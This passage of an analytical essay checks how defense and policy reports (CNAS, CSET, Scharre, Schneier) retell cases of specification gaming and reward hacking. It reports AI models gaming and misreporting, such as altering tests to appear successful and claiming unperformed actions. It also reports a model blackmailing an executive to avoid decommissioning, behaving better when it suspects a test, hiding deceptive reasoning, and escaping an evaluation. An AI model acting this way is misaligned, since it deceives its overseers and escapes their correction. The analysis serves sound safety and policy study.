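The boat is the best-described example. Readers learn that the targets renewed themselves and that circling through them earned more points than finishing the race, so they can see that the system was succeeding at something. CNAS also prints a picture of the boat. The primer makes two small mistakes. It describes "tight loops" where OpenAI described a large circle, and it calls the strategy "optimal" although OpenAI showed only that it scored more than finishing.

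The sentence about the deleted files is also accurate, and it doesn't imply that the program meant to cheat. But it leaves out that only one of GenProg's variants deleted the files, and that the others got perfect scores too, because a bug made the test function give full marks when it had nothing to compare. A reader who knew about the bug would probably see this example as different from the boat.

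CNAS's one sentence about falling creatures covers both Karl Sims's project and Peter Krcah's. It is a fair summary of both, but the phrase "movement goals" obscures that the researchers had chosen particular measures, and that creatures could score well on each measure by falling.

The primer misstates the objective in its Tetris example. It describes a bot that learned to pause the game "so that it would never lose", but Tom Murphy's program looked for ways to raise certain memory values, not to avoid losing. A reader of the primer will think that the designer asked the program not to lose and got a clever literal answer, when the actual objective was much less closely related to winning. The primer also introduces its examples as coming from reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, but Murphy's program used neither.

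The CNAS primer ends each story at the joke and leaves out what the researchers did afterwards, which is the evidence that best separates the two explanations. Readers would find the bug explanation more plausible if they knew that Sims stopped the falling and that the GenProg researchers eventually got working programs, but less plausible if they knew that Krcah changed his measure to stop one exploit and got another.

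### Eurisko's fleets and the rule that took credit

The primer's remaining example is a "naval strategy game that developed new rules for combat tactics", in which the top-scoring rule had learned to take credit for other rules. CNAS does not name Eurisko or its inventor, Douglas Lenat, and its wording implies that the game itself developed the rules.

The game was Traveller, which the Alicia Patterson Foundation's 1984 account describes as a futuristic war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with parts such as meson guns and beam lasers. Lenat himself lists the design of naval fleets among Eurisko's subjects, so CNAS did not invent the word "naval", but a defense official will probably picture destroyers. The phrase "combat tactics" is further from the source. Lenat found most of the battles tactically trivial, because the design of the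 two fleets decided them, and he had Eurisko look for rules about design.

It is also doubtful that the credit-taking rule arose in the game. Lenat calls the rule H59 and describes it in a separate part of his article, about Eurisko's work on heuristics themselves. He says it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, but not what the program was working on at the time. Lenat added heuristics H61, H62 and H63 by hand to manage the simulated battles, so if he numbered them in order, H59 came earlier, though this is weak evidence. The 1984 account also describes the rule separately from the tournament, among the program's bugs. Like CNAS, an entry about Eurisko on the discussion site LessWrong places the rule within the Traveller story.

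H59's Worth soon reached 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat puts "bug" in quotation marks when he introduces the case, and reports that this kind of behavior was particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they would have had access to any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not change.

The repair is consistent with the bug explanation, but it was hard to make because the access that let Eurisko improve itself also made ordinary safeguards useless. A security official would learn more from this difficulty than from a rule once getting undeserved credit.

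The fleet game did produce specification gaming, but in the ships Eurisko designed. Under the Traveller rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. Eurisko also found that an enemy could hardly ever hit a very small, agile ship. If Eurisko was losing, it could leave that ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again.

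After Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, the organizers banned repairs during battle, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. In 1982 Eurisko won again, this time with a fast, completely unarmored fleet instead of a slow, heavily armored one. Lenat later recalled that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. The ban had closed one loophole, but it didn't stop the program from winning with designs that other players thought absurd.

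Whether this counts as a fault depends on whose purpose one considers. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the loopholes helped him do so. He credits himself with about 60 percent of the victory because he weeded out bad rules every morning. The organizers wanted a game about sensible fleets. Lenat concedes that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real naval design, since most of it concerned the details of the game's rules. Anyone who uses a simulation to choose military equipment has reason to worry about this, and it is better documented than the lesson the primer draws from the fleet game.

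### Remedies for other problems

The CNAS primer offers no remedy in its passage on reward hacking. Elsewhere it recommends testing, human oversight and more safety research, but it proposes the first two for other problems.

CNAS discusses testing under the heading of predictability, after the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 2012 when its software made 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes. CNAS calls this a glitch and uses it to show that systems without machine learning can also surprise their users. It recommends better testing in realistic environments but warns that the risk will probably remain for complex autonomous systems. Testing could have caught the boat's behavior if somebody had watched it, but a test that checked only the score would have rated the boat above the human players.

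The primer recommends human oversight as a remedy for brittleness, a system's tendency to fail suddenly when its surroundings change, because a supervisor can step in and stop the system. In the reward-hacking examples, however, the surroundings did not change, and the systems scored well throughout. A supervisor would need to know what the designer wanted and judge the system's behavior by that rather than by its score. CNAS also warns that machines in cyberspace or electronic warfare may do harm before a person can respond.

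The third recommendation is that the US government spend more on AI safety to make systems more "robust, reliable, and explainable". These qualities are useful, but none concerns the choice of a goal. The boat reliably pursued the objective it was given, and OpenAI could easily explain its behavior. CNAS therefore attributes reward hacking to a proxy objective but recommends little that would improve an objective.

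The primer calls such safety problems unsolved and does not say when they will disappear. It warns that a world in which performance outpaces safety could be hazardous if nations race to field more capable systems. This concern is about safety research falling behind. CNAS does not claim here that a better optimizer would exploit the same bad goal more effectively, which is what the proxy explanation suggests.

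### Two of the same examples in *Army of None*

Scharre tells the Tetris and Eurisko stories in a chapter on advanced AI in *Army of None*, his 2018 book about autonomous weapons. He had led the Pentagon group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons. The two stories follow a thought experiment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI keeps people "safe and happy" by burying them in lead-lined coffins with heroin drips. Scharre calls such results "perverse instantiation" and uses the two programs to show that the problem is not merely hypothetical.

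The Tetris story has the same mistaken objective as in the primer. The account of Eurisko is fuller and includes the program's name, the rule's number and the score of 999, but the game is now a "computer role-playing game", and the rule again arises inside the game. Scharre explains that the programmer's framework permitted the rule and even made it the best possible one, because it always succeeded. He does not mention the protected code that Lenat added.

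Scharre explains more fully than the primer why good goals are hard to write. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an optimizer will often set anything its goal leaves unconstrained to an extreme value. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed, for example, will drain its battery to gain a fraction of a second. Scharre concludes that probably no set of rules is safe if a machine follows it rigidly. He therefore discusses research on machines that learn people's purposes by watching them, and on machines that let people correct them or switch them off. Unlike the primer's remedies, these deal with the objective, although Armstrong tells him that AI built to remain a tool might have some of the same dangers.

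The chapter ends with a DeepMind program that learned Breakout, a game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. After four hours, it discovered how to tunnel through the edge of the wall and bounce the ball along the top. Human players know this trick, and nobody would call it a malfunction. Scharre writes that the program found it by exploring possibilities, just as the other two programs found their exploits. This is a good argument for the proxy explanation. If the same process produces both the exploits and the best play, engineers cannot simply remove it as they would a faulty line of code.

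Scharre also presents a more conventional view. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tells him that the high risk comes from putting autonomous systems in control of life-and-death decisions, where a cyberattack or "bugs in the software" could do harm. Dietterich would rather have AI supply information and people take the actions. Scharre nevertheless expects misaligned goals to appear in future systems, including narrow ones, and thinks very simple programs have already given us reason to be careful.

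### How misalignment differs from unreliability

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, is written for officials who are already buying and testing powerful AI. It appeared two months after the Pentagon decided to accept some risk of "imperfect alignment" rather than move too slowly. Alignment here means making sure a system pursues the objectives people intend. CNAS argues that alignment is a separate problem from ordinary unreliability.

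The paper's examples of unreliability come from the Patriot air-defense system. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused the battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing and verification. CNAS considers this reasonably effective for conventional software, because engineers can follow its written rules. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behavior comes from up to trillions of numbers learned in training.

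CNAS then gives three differences between an unreliable system and a misaligned one:

- Greater capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it might make a misaligned one worse. A weapon that has learned to aim at the wrong things may only get better at finding them.
- A misaligned system can pass its tests, because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior there.
- An unreliable system may correct its mistakes, while a misaligned one may take many consistent steps toward the wrong objective and resist correction.

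The argument explains more clearly than the 2018 primer why buying better technology might not help, and on the fifth question it supports the proxy explanation. But it rests mostly on definitions. It compares the real Patriot failures, which killed 31 people, with a hypothetical misaligned weapon. CNAS also chose clear examples of both kinds of failure. GenProg's deleted files would be harder to classify, because an ordinary error in a test created the wrong objective. An engineer who traced the code would find and repair that error, just as CNAS expects for conventional software.

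The paper also discusses a cause of misalignment that the primer did not, goal misgeneralization, in which the designer's objective may be correct but the system learns a different one. CNAS describes an agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. The training levels had given the agent no reason to distinguish getting the coin from going right. A better reward would not necessarily have helped, since the reward was already correct.

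### From the boat to the grasping arm

*Off Target* does not reuse the five examples from 2018. It illustrates specification gaming with the robotic arm that learned from human feedback to put itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The retelling is accurate and makes clear what the researchers wanted and what the training rewarded, but it leaves out the white lines that OpenAI added to show depth.

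CNAS describes specification gaming as learning "to cheat the specified reward", but soon clarifies that neither the arm nor the agent in the coin game was knowingly deceptive or had any concept of deception. CNAS is more careful here than its source, OpenAI, which wrote in 2017 of agents that trick their evaluators. The distinction also supports the paper's next point, that language models trained on human writing about strategy and deceit do have a general capacity for awareness of deception.

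CNAS does not explain why it chose the arm, but the most likely reason is that the arm fits the argument about testing. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it was not racing, but the people judging the arm watched it and still approved. An official who has to accept or reject a system is in a similar position to those judges. CNAS itself makes the comparison with current products, saying that a model that writes code may learn to pass automated checks without writing correct code, and that a model that writes analysis may learn to look rigorous.

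Training had also changed. Earlier models had learned mainly by predicting text, but according to CNAS, a growing share of progress since late 2024 had come from reinforcement learning, in which language models earn rewards for solving a math problem or completing a programming task. This method also rewards any shortcut that scores as success, so a problem that policymakers had encountered in 2018 through examples from games now affected the products that defense agencies wanted to buy. The 2026 report could therefore cite the behavior of commercial models, which the 2018 primer could not have done.

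These differences do not show that CNAS changed its position. The two reports have different authors, although *Off Target* thanks Scharre for feedback, and CNAS publishes such work as the views of its authors alone. The primer covers the subject in a few paragraphs, while *Off Target* is almost entirely about it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the 2026 paper. CNAS says it keeps editorial control, and nothing in either text indicates that funding determined the argument.

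### Later models with lower rates

*Off Target* includes evidence that more capable models do not always behave worse. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were much more capable than earlier models and also had a pronounced tendency toward reward hacking. Later releases from both companies were more capable still but had lower rates of misaligned behavior. CNAS concludes that developers' countermeasures sometimes keep pace with capability and sometimes fall behind.

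Both claims can be true. The warning about capability concerns a system that keeps the wrong objective while becoming better at pursuing it. But developers change the training between releases, which also changes what the model learns to pursue. The lower rates are therefore good evidence that misalignment need not grow with every new model, but weaker evidence that developers have solved the problem, since CNAS does not break down the improvement by cause.

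Some of the improvement may also exist only in tests, if models behave better when they detect signs of a test. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the later models, indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, misaligned behavior became more common.

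CNAS also warns buyers that punishing bad behavior can backfire. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some openly describe plans to deceive or to get around an instruction. If a government rejects models whose reasoning contains such plans, developers may train the models to stop writing them down. The behavior could then continue with the evidence of it removed, which is a more serious problem than a patch that only fails.

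### Whether the tests are too contrived

Much of the public argument about misaligned models concerns experiments that critics consider unrealistic, and *Off Target* relies on one of them. In June 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly used the affair for blackmail.

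The objection is that the researchers arranged nearly every circumstance to make blackmail the obvious next step. A model may have been continuing the story it was given, which would make the result weak evidence of how an office assistant with ordinary email would behave. CNAS calls this criticism reasonable. It adds that Anthropic's researchers themselves acknowledged that the scenario was implausible, and that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems.

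CNAS replies that misaligned behavior in a contrived scenario "is still failure", and that it limits what developers can promise about more ordinary scenarios. One case is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model will never blackmail anyone, however artificial the setting. But such a case doesn't show how often to expect the behavior, and a defense agency needs some idea of that to weigh the risk against a military advantage.

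The paper's argument about war helps more, although CNAS does not present it as part of its reply. Conflict produces unfamiliar situations, and an enemy will try to create them. A combination of cues that seems implausible in an office is more plausible when an enemy is deliberately arranging it to make the system fail. Still, this is a reason to run the tests in military settings, and CNAS acknowledges that research on whether such settings affect misaligned behavior is limited.

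CNAS also cites behavior from more realistic conditions. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed the tests for a programming task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even after being told not to. These failures are much less dramatic than blackmail, but the altered tests are a closer match for specification gaming, because the blackmail scenario presented the model with a threat or a conflict between goals and had no faulty score to exploit. The objection about contrived tests therefore weakens the case for specification gaming less than it weakens the paper's wider case about misalignment.

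*Off Target* goes well beyond the general call for testing in 2018. CNAS wants agencies to treat alignment as a separate issue when they buy, test and deploy AI, and to build test environments that closely resemble real security systems. It suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. It also wants agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. A team of people gets the access the model would have, such as email and code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards would miss. An agency can learn from such an exercise without first determining how often models misbehave outside the laboratory. But the exercise tests only the safeguards and does not change the model's objective.

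## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology: two briefs of 2021

Between CNAS's two reports, CSET published two briefs that use some of the same laboratory stories. CSET is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service and, like CNAS, writes mainly for officials. In July 2021, Arnold and Toner covered AI accidents in general. In December, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner 2021) covered only specification. Helen Toner, who co-wrote both, was CSET's director of strategy, Zachary Arnold was a research fellow there, and Tim Rudner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford. The readers named in the acknowledgments of both briefs include Vishal Maini, co-author of DeepMind's post on specification, robustness and assurance, and those in the second also include Paul Scharre.

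### Two blackouts at one power company

Arnold and Toner turn DeepMind's three headings into three kinds of failure. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one people intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Arnold and Toner illustrate each kind with short fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents.

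Two of these scenarios involve the same imaginary power company, and together they show why fixing a bug may not be enough. The company's software starts power plants when it predicts a profit and shuts them down when it predicts a loss. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed, so the software shuts down several plants and blacks out the region. This is a robustness failure, and the company responds by adding a filter for obviously wrong data.

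A year later, the improved software makes large profits during a heat wave by constantly speeding up and slowing down the turbines. Its algorithm does not account for wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, causing more blackouts. The filter was a sensible repair, but it could not prevent this specification failure because none of the data was wrong. An invented story can't show how often such failures happen, but a manager who reads both halves can see that the first repair did not fix the specification.

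### One sentence on the boat and the robot

Arnold and Toner accurately define reward hacking as meeting the exact objective while missing the goal behind it. They report that researchers have seen it in the laboratory "over and over again" and give two examples, a boat "learning to set itself on fire to earn points" and a robot "learning to trick its human monitor".

In OpenAI's account, the boat earned points by hitting targets and kept catching fire along the way, but the fires did not add to its score. Someone who knows only CSET's sentence will probably think the game rewarded fires, which would be a bizarre programming mistake and easy to correct. The real score seemed reasonable enough that OpenAI used it to measure racing.

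The sentence about the robotic arm that put its hand between the camera and an object doesn't mention that the arm's training rewarded whatever the people watching preferred. The word "monitor" suggests a supervisor checking the robot's work, but the robot was trained to win that supervisor's approval. Without this detail, the machine seems dishonest, and the natural remedy seems to be a more alert supervisor.

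Arnold and Toner hope that most such failures will be "identified in testing and fixed" before anyone relies on the system. But they warn that "even the most rigorous testing" cannot anticipate every way a system might misinterpret its instructions, and that even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur as AI spreads.

An invented example illustrates this warning. Suppose a fault appears on average once in a million hours of operation. A company that tests its product for 10,000 hours has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. If it then sells a thousand copies and each runs for 10,000 hours, the fault should appear about ten times.

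But the same argument applies to a rare fault in a car's brakes. It leaves out that, in specification gaming, training searches for high scores. An exploit that random testing would almost never hit may therefore become the system's normal behavior, as happened with the overflow in Feldt's landing software. "Misinterpret" is also a misleading word for the boat's behavior, since the boat scored very well. Arnold and Toner are right to doubt that testing is enough, but their reason would fit the bug explanation just as well.

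Much of their other language also suggests ordinary unreliability. They warn that competition leads organizations to deploy "buggy AI systems" and that an "AI glitch" may do harm before anyone can intervene. In an interview for the Journal of Political Risk's *The Risks of AI*, Toner warned against fielding systems that are "buggy, hackable, or unpredictable". In the July brief, she and Arnold say that better technology may make AI less prone to accidents, though probably not by enough. They do not mention that a better optimizer might exploit a bad objective more effectively.

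Arnold and Toner's recommendations cover accidents of every kind. They want the government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it already does for aviation, fund safety research, and cooperate with other countries, possibly including China. They also propose a National AI Testbed, a digital platform where developers could test their systems in standardized environments. The research funding could help with specification, which they list among the problems to solve. The testbed would help less unless somebody could first define good behavior, because a standard test also relies on a score. They acknowledge that safe AI has no commonly accepted definition.

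### Wishes, blueprint and behavior

The December brief presents the proxy explanation much better. It is the fourth in a series that CSET began by contrasting machine learning with aircraft engineering. Engineers can validate an aircraft's control systems and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but nobody can yet do the same for a machine learning system.

Rudner and Toner trace specification problems to the proxy that designers write into the objective function, the formula that training optimizes. The more complex the task, the harder it is to find a good proxy. They also observe that much of the past decade's progress came in tasks where a good enough proxy was fairly easy to find. Labeling a fixed set of pictures correctly is a decent stand-in for labeling any picture correctly. Predicting the next word turned out to be a powerful, though flawed, stand-in for giving sensible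 answers. An official impressed by these successes should therefore ask whether the task at hand has an equally good proxy.

They distinguish three levels of specification:

- The **ideal specification** is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants.
- The **design specification** is the proxy that the designer puts into the system.
- The **revealed specification** is what the system actually does.

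The terms come from DeepMind's 2018 work, which Analytics India Magazine summarized with the words "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

Rudner and Toner use a robot that carries a mug as their example. Ideally, it should move the mug to another place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. Their design specification encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. They don't give a formula, but this one would fit:

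score = −(seconds late) − 50 × (mug in the wrong place) − 10 × (times too close to another object)

The terms in brackets count 1 for each occurrence, and the best possible score is zero. The formula has no term for breaking the mug, so a robot that arrives on time, keeps clear of everything and breaks the mug by slamming it down on the right spot still gets a perfect score. Rudner and Toner included an unbroken mug in the ideal specification but left it out of the design specification, and they don't comment on the omission. Whether or not they intended it, the omission shows how easily a requirement can be lost when someone turns a goal into a formula.

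The same three levels fit their other examples:

| Case | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Finish the race | Score points | Circle through targets |
| Tic-tac-toe program | Play well | Win games | Crash the opponent's software |
| Social media | Engage users without radicalizing any of them | Engage users | Show some users extremist content |
| Résumé screening | Find strong candidates | Find résumés like those of past hires | Give lower ratings to women's résumés |
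| Staff training | Employees who understand a topic | Attendance once a year | Employees who mostly ignore the session |

The boat's problem lies entirely in the gap between the ideal and the design, because circling was a very good way to score points. A mug robot that drops mugs because it has had too little training has a different problem, since its behavior falls short of its design. The scheme helps distinguish these cases, and the proxy explanation applies only to the boat.

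It is less useful for software bugs. Rudner and Toner describe the design specification both as the one "actually incorporated into the system" and as the proxy that the designer "chooses to implement". These are usually the same, but they differed in Feldt's landing software. He chose to reward low mechanical stress, and the program also rewarded forces too large for the computer to store. Under the first description, the overflow was part of the design, so the software correctly followed a faulty proxy. Under the second, the design was sound and a bug kept the code from carrying it out.

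A gap between wish and behavior also does not show that machine learning is to blame. Soon after DeepMind introduced the terms, Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote on an engineers' mailing list that the problem is not restricted to machine learning "or even to software" (Alexander 2018, *AI and safety*).

### A dolphin paid by the piece

Rudner and Toner describe the boat more accurately than the July brief did. In their account, looping in a harbor is the best way for the boat to earn points, and it catches fire instead of finishing the race. They write "harbor" where OpenAI wrote "lagoon", but unlike the July brief, they don't say the fire earns the points. Their clause about tic-tac-toe is also accurate.

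The next example describes two cases as simulator bugs: robots that "wiggled" up walls and agents that "surfed" on boxes. Engineers found and fixed the wall-climbing bug in NERO, but Baker and colleagues reported no patch for box surfing.

The dolphin is new to this set of stories. It lived in captivity in Mississippi, where its handlers gave it fish for bringing them trash. It stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces so it could exchange each one for a fish. Rudner and Toner conclude: "Like humans and animals, machines respond to the incentives presented to them."

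The dolphin example is a very good way to explain a proxy objective to someone who has never written a program. No code was involved, so a software bug can't be the cause. The handlers wanted a clean pool but rewarded the dolphin for pieces of trash, and tearing up the trash produced more pieces without making the pool any cleaner. The example also makes it easy to see why a less clever dolphin would have caused less trouble.

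But the comparison suggests too much foresight. The dolphin apparently saved trash for later, whereas the boat need not have had a plan or any idea that points were desirable. The dolphin example explains what was wrong with the reward better than it explains how a machine finds the loophole.

### Which problems belong to engineers

Rudner and Toner present simulator bugs as examples of specification gaming but largely set them aside. The simplest problems, such as a simulated robot doing something physically impossible, "usually become obvious" well before deployment. Catching them is a job for engineers and "less relevant for high-level decision-makers". Rudner and Toner think officials should worry more about subtle misspecifications, which may become apparent only after a long time or when many people use a system.

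Rudner and Toner's main example is social media, where recommendation systems appear to promote extremist content because it keeps some users engaged, the same reason CNAS gave for YouTube. They add in an endnote that the companies have changed how their systems use engagement, partly to reduce such problems, but that it is unclear whether this worked. The July brief describes platforms continually adding emergency updates and patches.

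There is a good case for dividing the problems this way. Anyone watching a robot wiggle up a simulated wall can see that it has failed, and the trick will not work on a real wall. A minister cannot inspect a physics engine but can ask what a recommendation system maximizes. Officials who heard mostly about such robots might also decide that the whole subject was debugging and leave it to their contractors.

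However, this division is based on how soon people notice a problem, and a reader could easily mistake it for a division by cause. Karl Sims's simulated creatures show the difference. His walkers exploited a poor measure and his swimmers exploited errors in the simulator's arithmetic, but the same kind of search found both tricks. An official who hears only about the walkers would miss the swimmers' evidence that the optimizer can find weaknesses its designers don't know about. It can still do this after engineers fix the arithmetic, and the objective may have weaknesses too.

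Testing may even turn an obvious problem into a subtle one. After Charles Ofria repaired the test that his digital organisms had exploited, they evolved to perform the forbidden tasks only some of the time, which let many pass. We can't tell from one experiment how common this is. But engineers can only remove the exploits they notice, so those left in a finished product will tend to be hard to notice. If so, the engineers' problem and the policymakers' problem are two stages of the same process.

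The résumé tool does not fit the division very well either. Amazon trained it on the résumés of its past hires, and it learned to rate résumés lower if they contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The misspecification is certainly subtle, but Amazon's engineers discovered it after several months, and Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how much anyone used the tool in practice. Their example of a problem for policymakers may therefore be one that engineers caught.

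For any proposed use of machine learning, they suggest that policymakers ask what objective the system has and what perverse behavior that objective might encourage. These are excellent questions, more practical than anything in CNAS's 2018 primer. But the second is hard to answer without knowing about bugs. The tic-tac-toe program's objective was to win, and nobody would have thought distant moves were a danger without knowing that such moves could make the other programs run out of memory. Officials who leave bugs to engineers will therefore need those engineers' help when they ask this question.

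Even ordinary bugs can be the responsibility of senior officials. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the USS McCain collision of 2017 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. It concludes that in each case, senior officials' and contractors' decisions about how to develop the software were central to making it a source of risk. In the Patriot case, it found a serious disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors. None of the four cases involved specification gaming, so they are a fair test of the claim that bugs matter less to decision-makers. Arnold and Toner made a similar point in July 2021, warning that competitive pressure leads organizations to cut corners on testing.

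Exploits can also reach beyond the test environment. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Rogoff recounts that in 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation used an unknown software flaw to get out and break into a real company. He explains that the models were pursuing the objective they had been given.

### Three remedies without guarantees

Unlike the CNAS primer, the December brief offers remedies that change the objective. Rudner and Toner describe three and are frank about their limits.

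A system that learns from demonstrations imitates a person performing the task. A boat trained to copy someone steering to the finish line would have been much less likely to circle in a lagoon. But people can only demonstrate what they can do, and buyers often want a machine because people are too slow or the task is too large, as in missile defense.

Rudner and Toner illustrate learning from human feedback, the method of Christiano and colleagues, with a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip after people had compared hundreds of pairs of videos. They don't mention the grasping arm, although it came from the same line of research and Toner had used it as an example of reward hacking in the July brief. A policymaker who read both briefs would therefore not learn that this failure and the remedy described in December involved the same method.

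Inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants instead of a definitive statement of it. Suppose engineers write the mug robot's score in a test kitchen that contains no laptops. The score has no penalty for putting a wet mug on a laptop, so a conventional robot would treat doing so as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that the engineers would have written the same score whether or not they cared about laptops. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, and ruining a laptop would lose 100 points if the engineers did care, the expected loss is 50 points. The robot will then avoid the laptop unless going around it would lose more than that.

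Rudner and Toner report that this approach has made systems more cautious and more likely to seek correction, because they do not act confidently in unfamiliar situations. That would help with the laptop, but it is less clear that it would have helped with the boat, which found its exploit in the same game that OpenAI had chosen the score for.

The briefs conclude that the available methods are hard to use or too expensive for many systems, and that even human feedback and inverse reward design do not guarantee against specification problems. In 2021 there was also no widely applicable test or theory that could ensure that a system would behave as its designer wished. The point about cost is somewhat dated, since companies now routinely train chatbots with human feedback, but this wider use does not guarantee that the chatbots are free of specification problems.

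They think machine learning will suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until research makes significant progress, and they expect specification problems to become more serious as systems take on more complex tasks in more complex environments. This is closer to the proxy explanation than anything in the July brief, because on this account the problem gets worse as AI advances. However, they attribute the growing danger to harder tasks, not to optimizers getting better at finding loopholes in the same task.

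### What reached defense readers

National Defense magazine covered only the July brief. Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* opens with a scenario in which a missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches. The system fires interceptors, China's radar detects them, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. The system fails by misclassifying an unusual image, which is a robustness failure rather than specification gaming.

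Tadjdeh then goes through the three headings and quotes CSET's definition of a specification failure, in which a system tries to achieve "something subtly different" from what people intended. Tadjdeh gives neither the boat nor any other example with it. The definition hints at the proxy explanation but doesn't explain where the different goal comes from. In the brief, Arnold and Toner go on to explain that designers give the system a rule that captures only part of what they want. A reader who has only the definition could just as well imagine a machine that misunderstood its orders or developed a purpose of its own.

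The brief made this outcome likely. Its two scenarios about weapons, the phantom launches and a targeting system that insurgents fool with painted graphics, both illustrate robustness. For specification, a defense reporter would have found only examples about power plants, navigation apps and a computer chip factory. Toner also told Tadjdeh that the military could face all three kinds of failure but that robustness was a top concern. That may well have been the right priority in 2021, when few military systems learned by pursuing rewards. Robustness failures are not simple to fix, however, and CSET has warned elsewhere that attempts to make AI more robust tend to involve trade-offs in performance.

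The missile scenario circulated more widely than the categories. The article appeared on September 8, 2021, and two days later Salisbury CND, a local disarmament group, reposted its first two paragraphs as *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021). *Algorithmic Warfare* mentions only one accident, the phantom launches.

OODA Loop's *"AI Accidents" Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), an earlier retelling for security readers, kept more of the explanation. It describes reward hacking as meeting the stated objective while missing the point entirely. But it illustrates this with Joshua, the computer that heads toward nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, in place of a documented experiment. It also gives the wrong objective for the software in CSET's chip factory example, energy efficiency instead of avoiding unplanned outages on the packaging line, so readers cannot see why destroying the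 factory's machines would count as a success.

The December brief received coverage too, with an article in EE Times, a publication for electronics engineers, according to CSET's *Specifying Objectives Is Key to AI Safety*. CSET's fuller account of proxy objectives, written for policymakers, therefore also reached engineers, to whom it had assigned the simulator bugs.

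## Cybersecurity writers, weapons-safety engineers and official documents

Rudner and Toner left simulator bugs for engineers to deal with. Security experts and weapons-safety engineers, who both work with faulty systems, have also written about AI that meets its objective in unwanted ways. Security experts look for loopholes that an attacker could use, while weapons-safety engineers have to convince skeptical colleagues that a system is safe enough to field.

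### Hacks that follow the rules

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School, calls such behavior hacking. In his sense, a hack is something that a system allows although its designers neither intended nor anticipated it. The hacker follows the rules and defeats their purpose, as tax lawyers do when they move a company's profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to a tax haven. He gives these examples from AI:

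| Case | Goal as Schneier gives it | What the system did | Source he cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer player | Score against the goalkeeper | Kicked the ball out, so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in and leave the goal open | Research paper |
| Block stacker | Stack blocks, measured by the height of one block's bottom face | Turned the block upside down | Research paper |
| Creature with an adjustable body | Reach a distant finish line | Grew tall and fell across the line | Research article |
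| Robot vacuum | Avoid hitting its bumper sensors | Drove backwards, because it had no sensors there | Twitter post |
| Driverless car | Maintain a high speed | Spun in circles | Twitter post |

Schneier's essay doesn't mention the boat. Its falling creature resembles those of Karl Sims and Peter Krcah, but the endnote cites a 2018 project by David Ha. Sims measured speed and Krcah measured height, while Ha's creature had to cross a line. At least three designers using different measures have therefore had creatures satisfy them by falling over, which is hard to attribute to one programmer's mistake.

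The vacuum is a useful example because it was a real machine, so a simulator bug can't explain its behavior. But a Twitter post is weak evidence, and the story seems incomplete. A vacuum rewarded only for avoiding bumper contact could have stood still, so the programmer presumably rewarded movement too.

### How a hack differs from a bug or a bad proxy

Schneier tells readers who blame these cases on poorly specified goals that "you would be correct", and to that extent he agrees with the proxy explanation. But he is more interested in the search for loopholes than in the goal. He thinks every system of rules has loopholes and any good optimizer will find some of them, whether an AI designer or a legislature wrote the rules.

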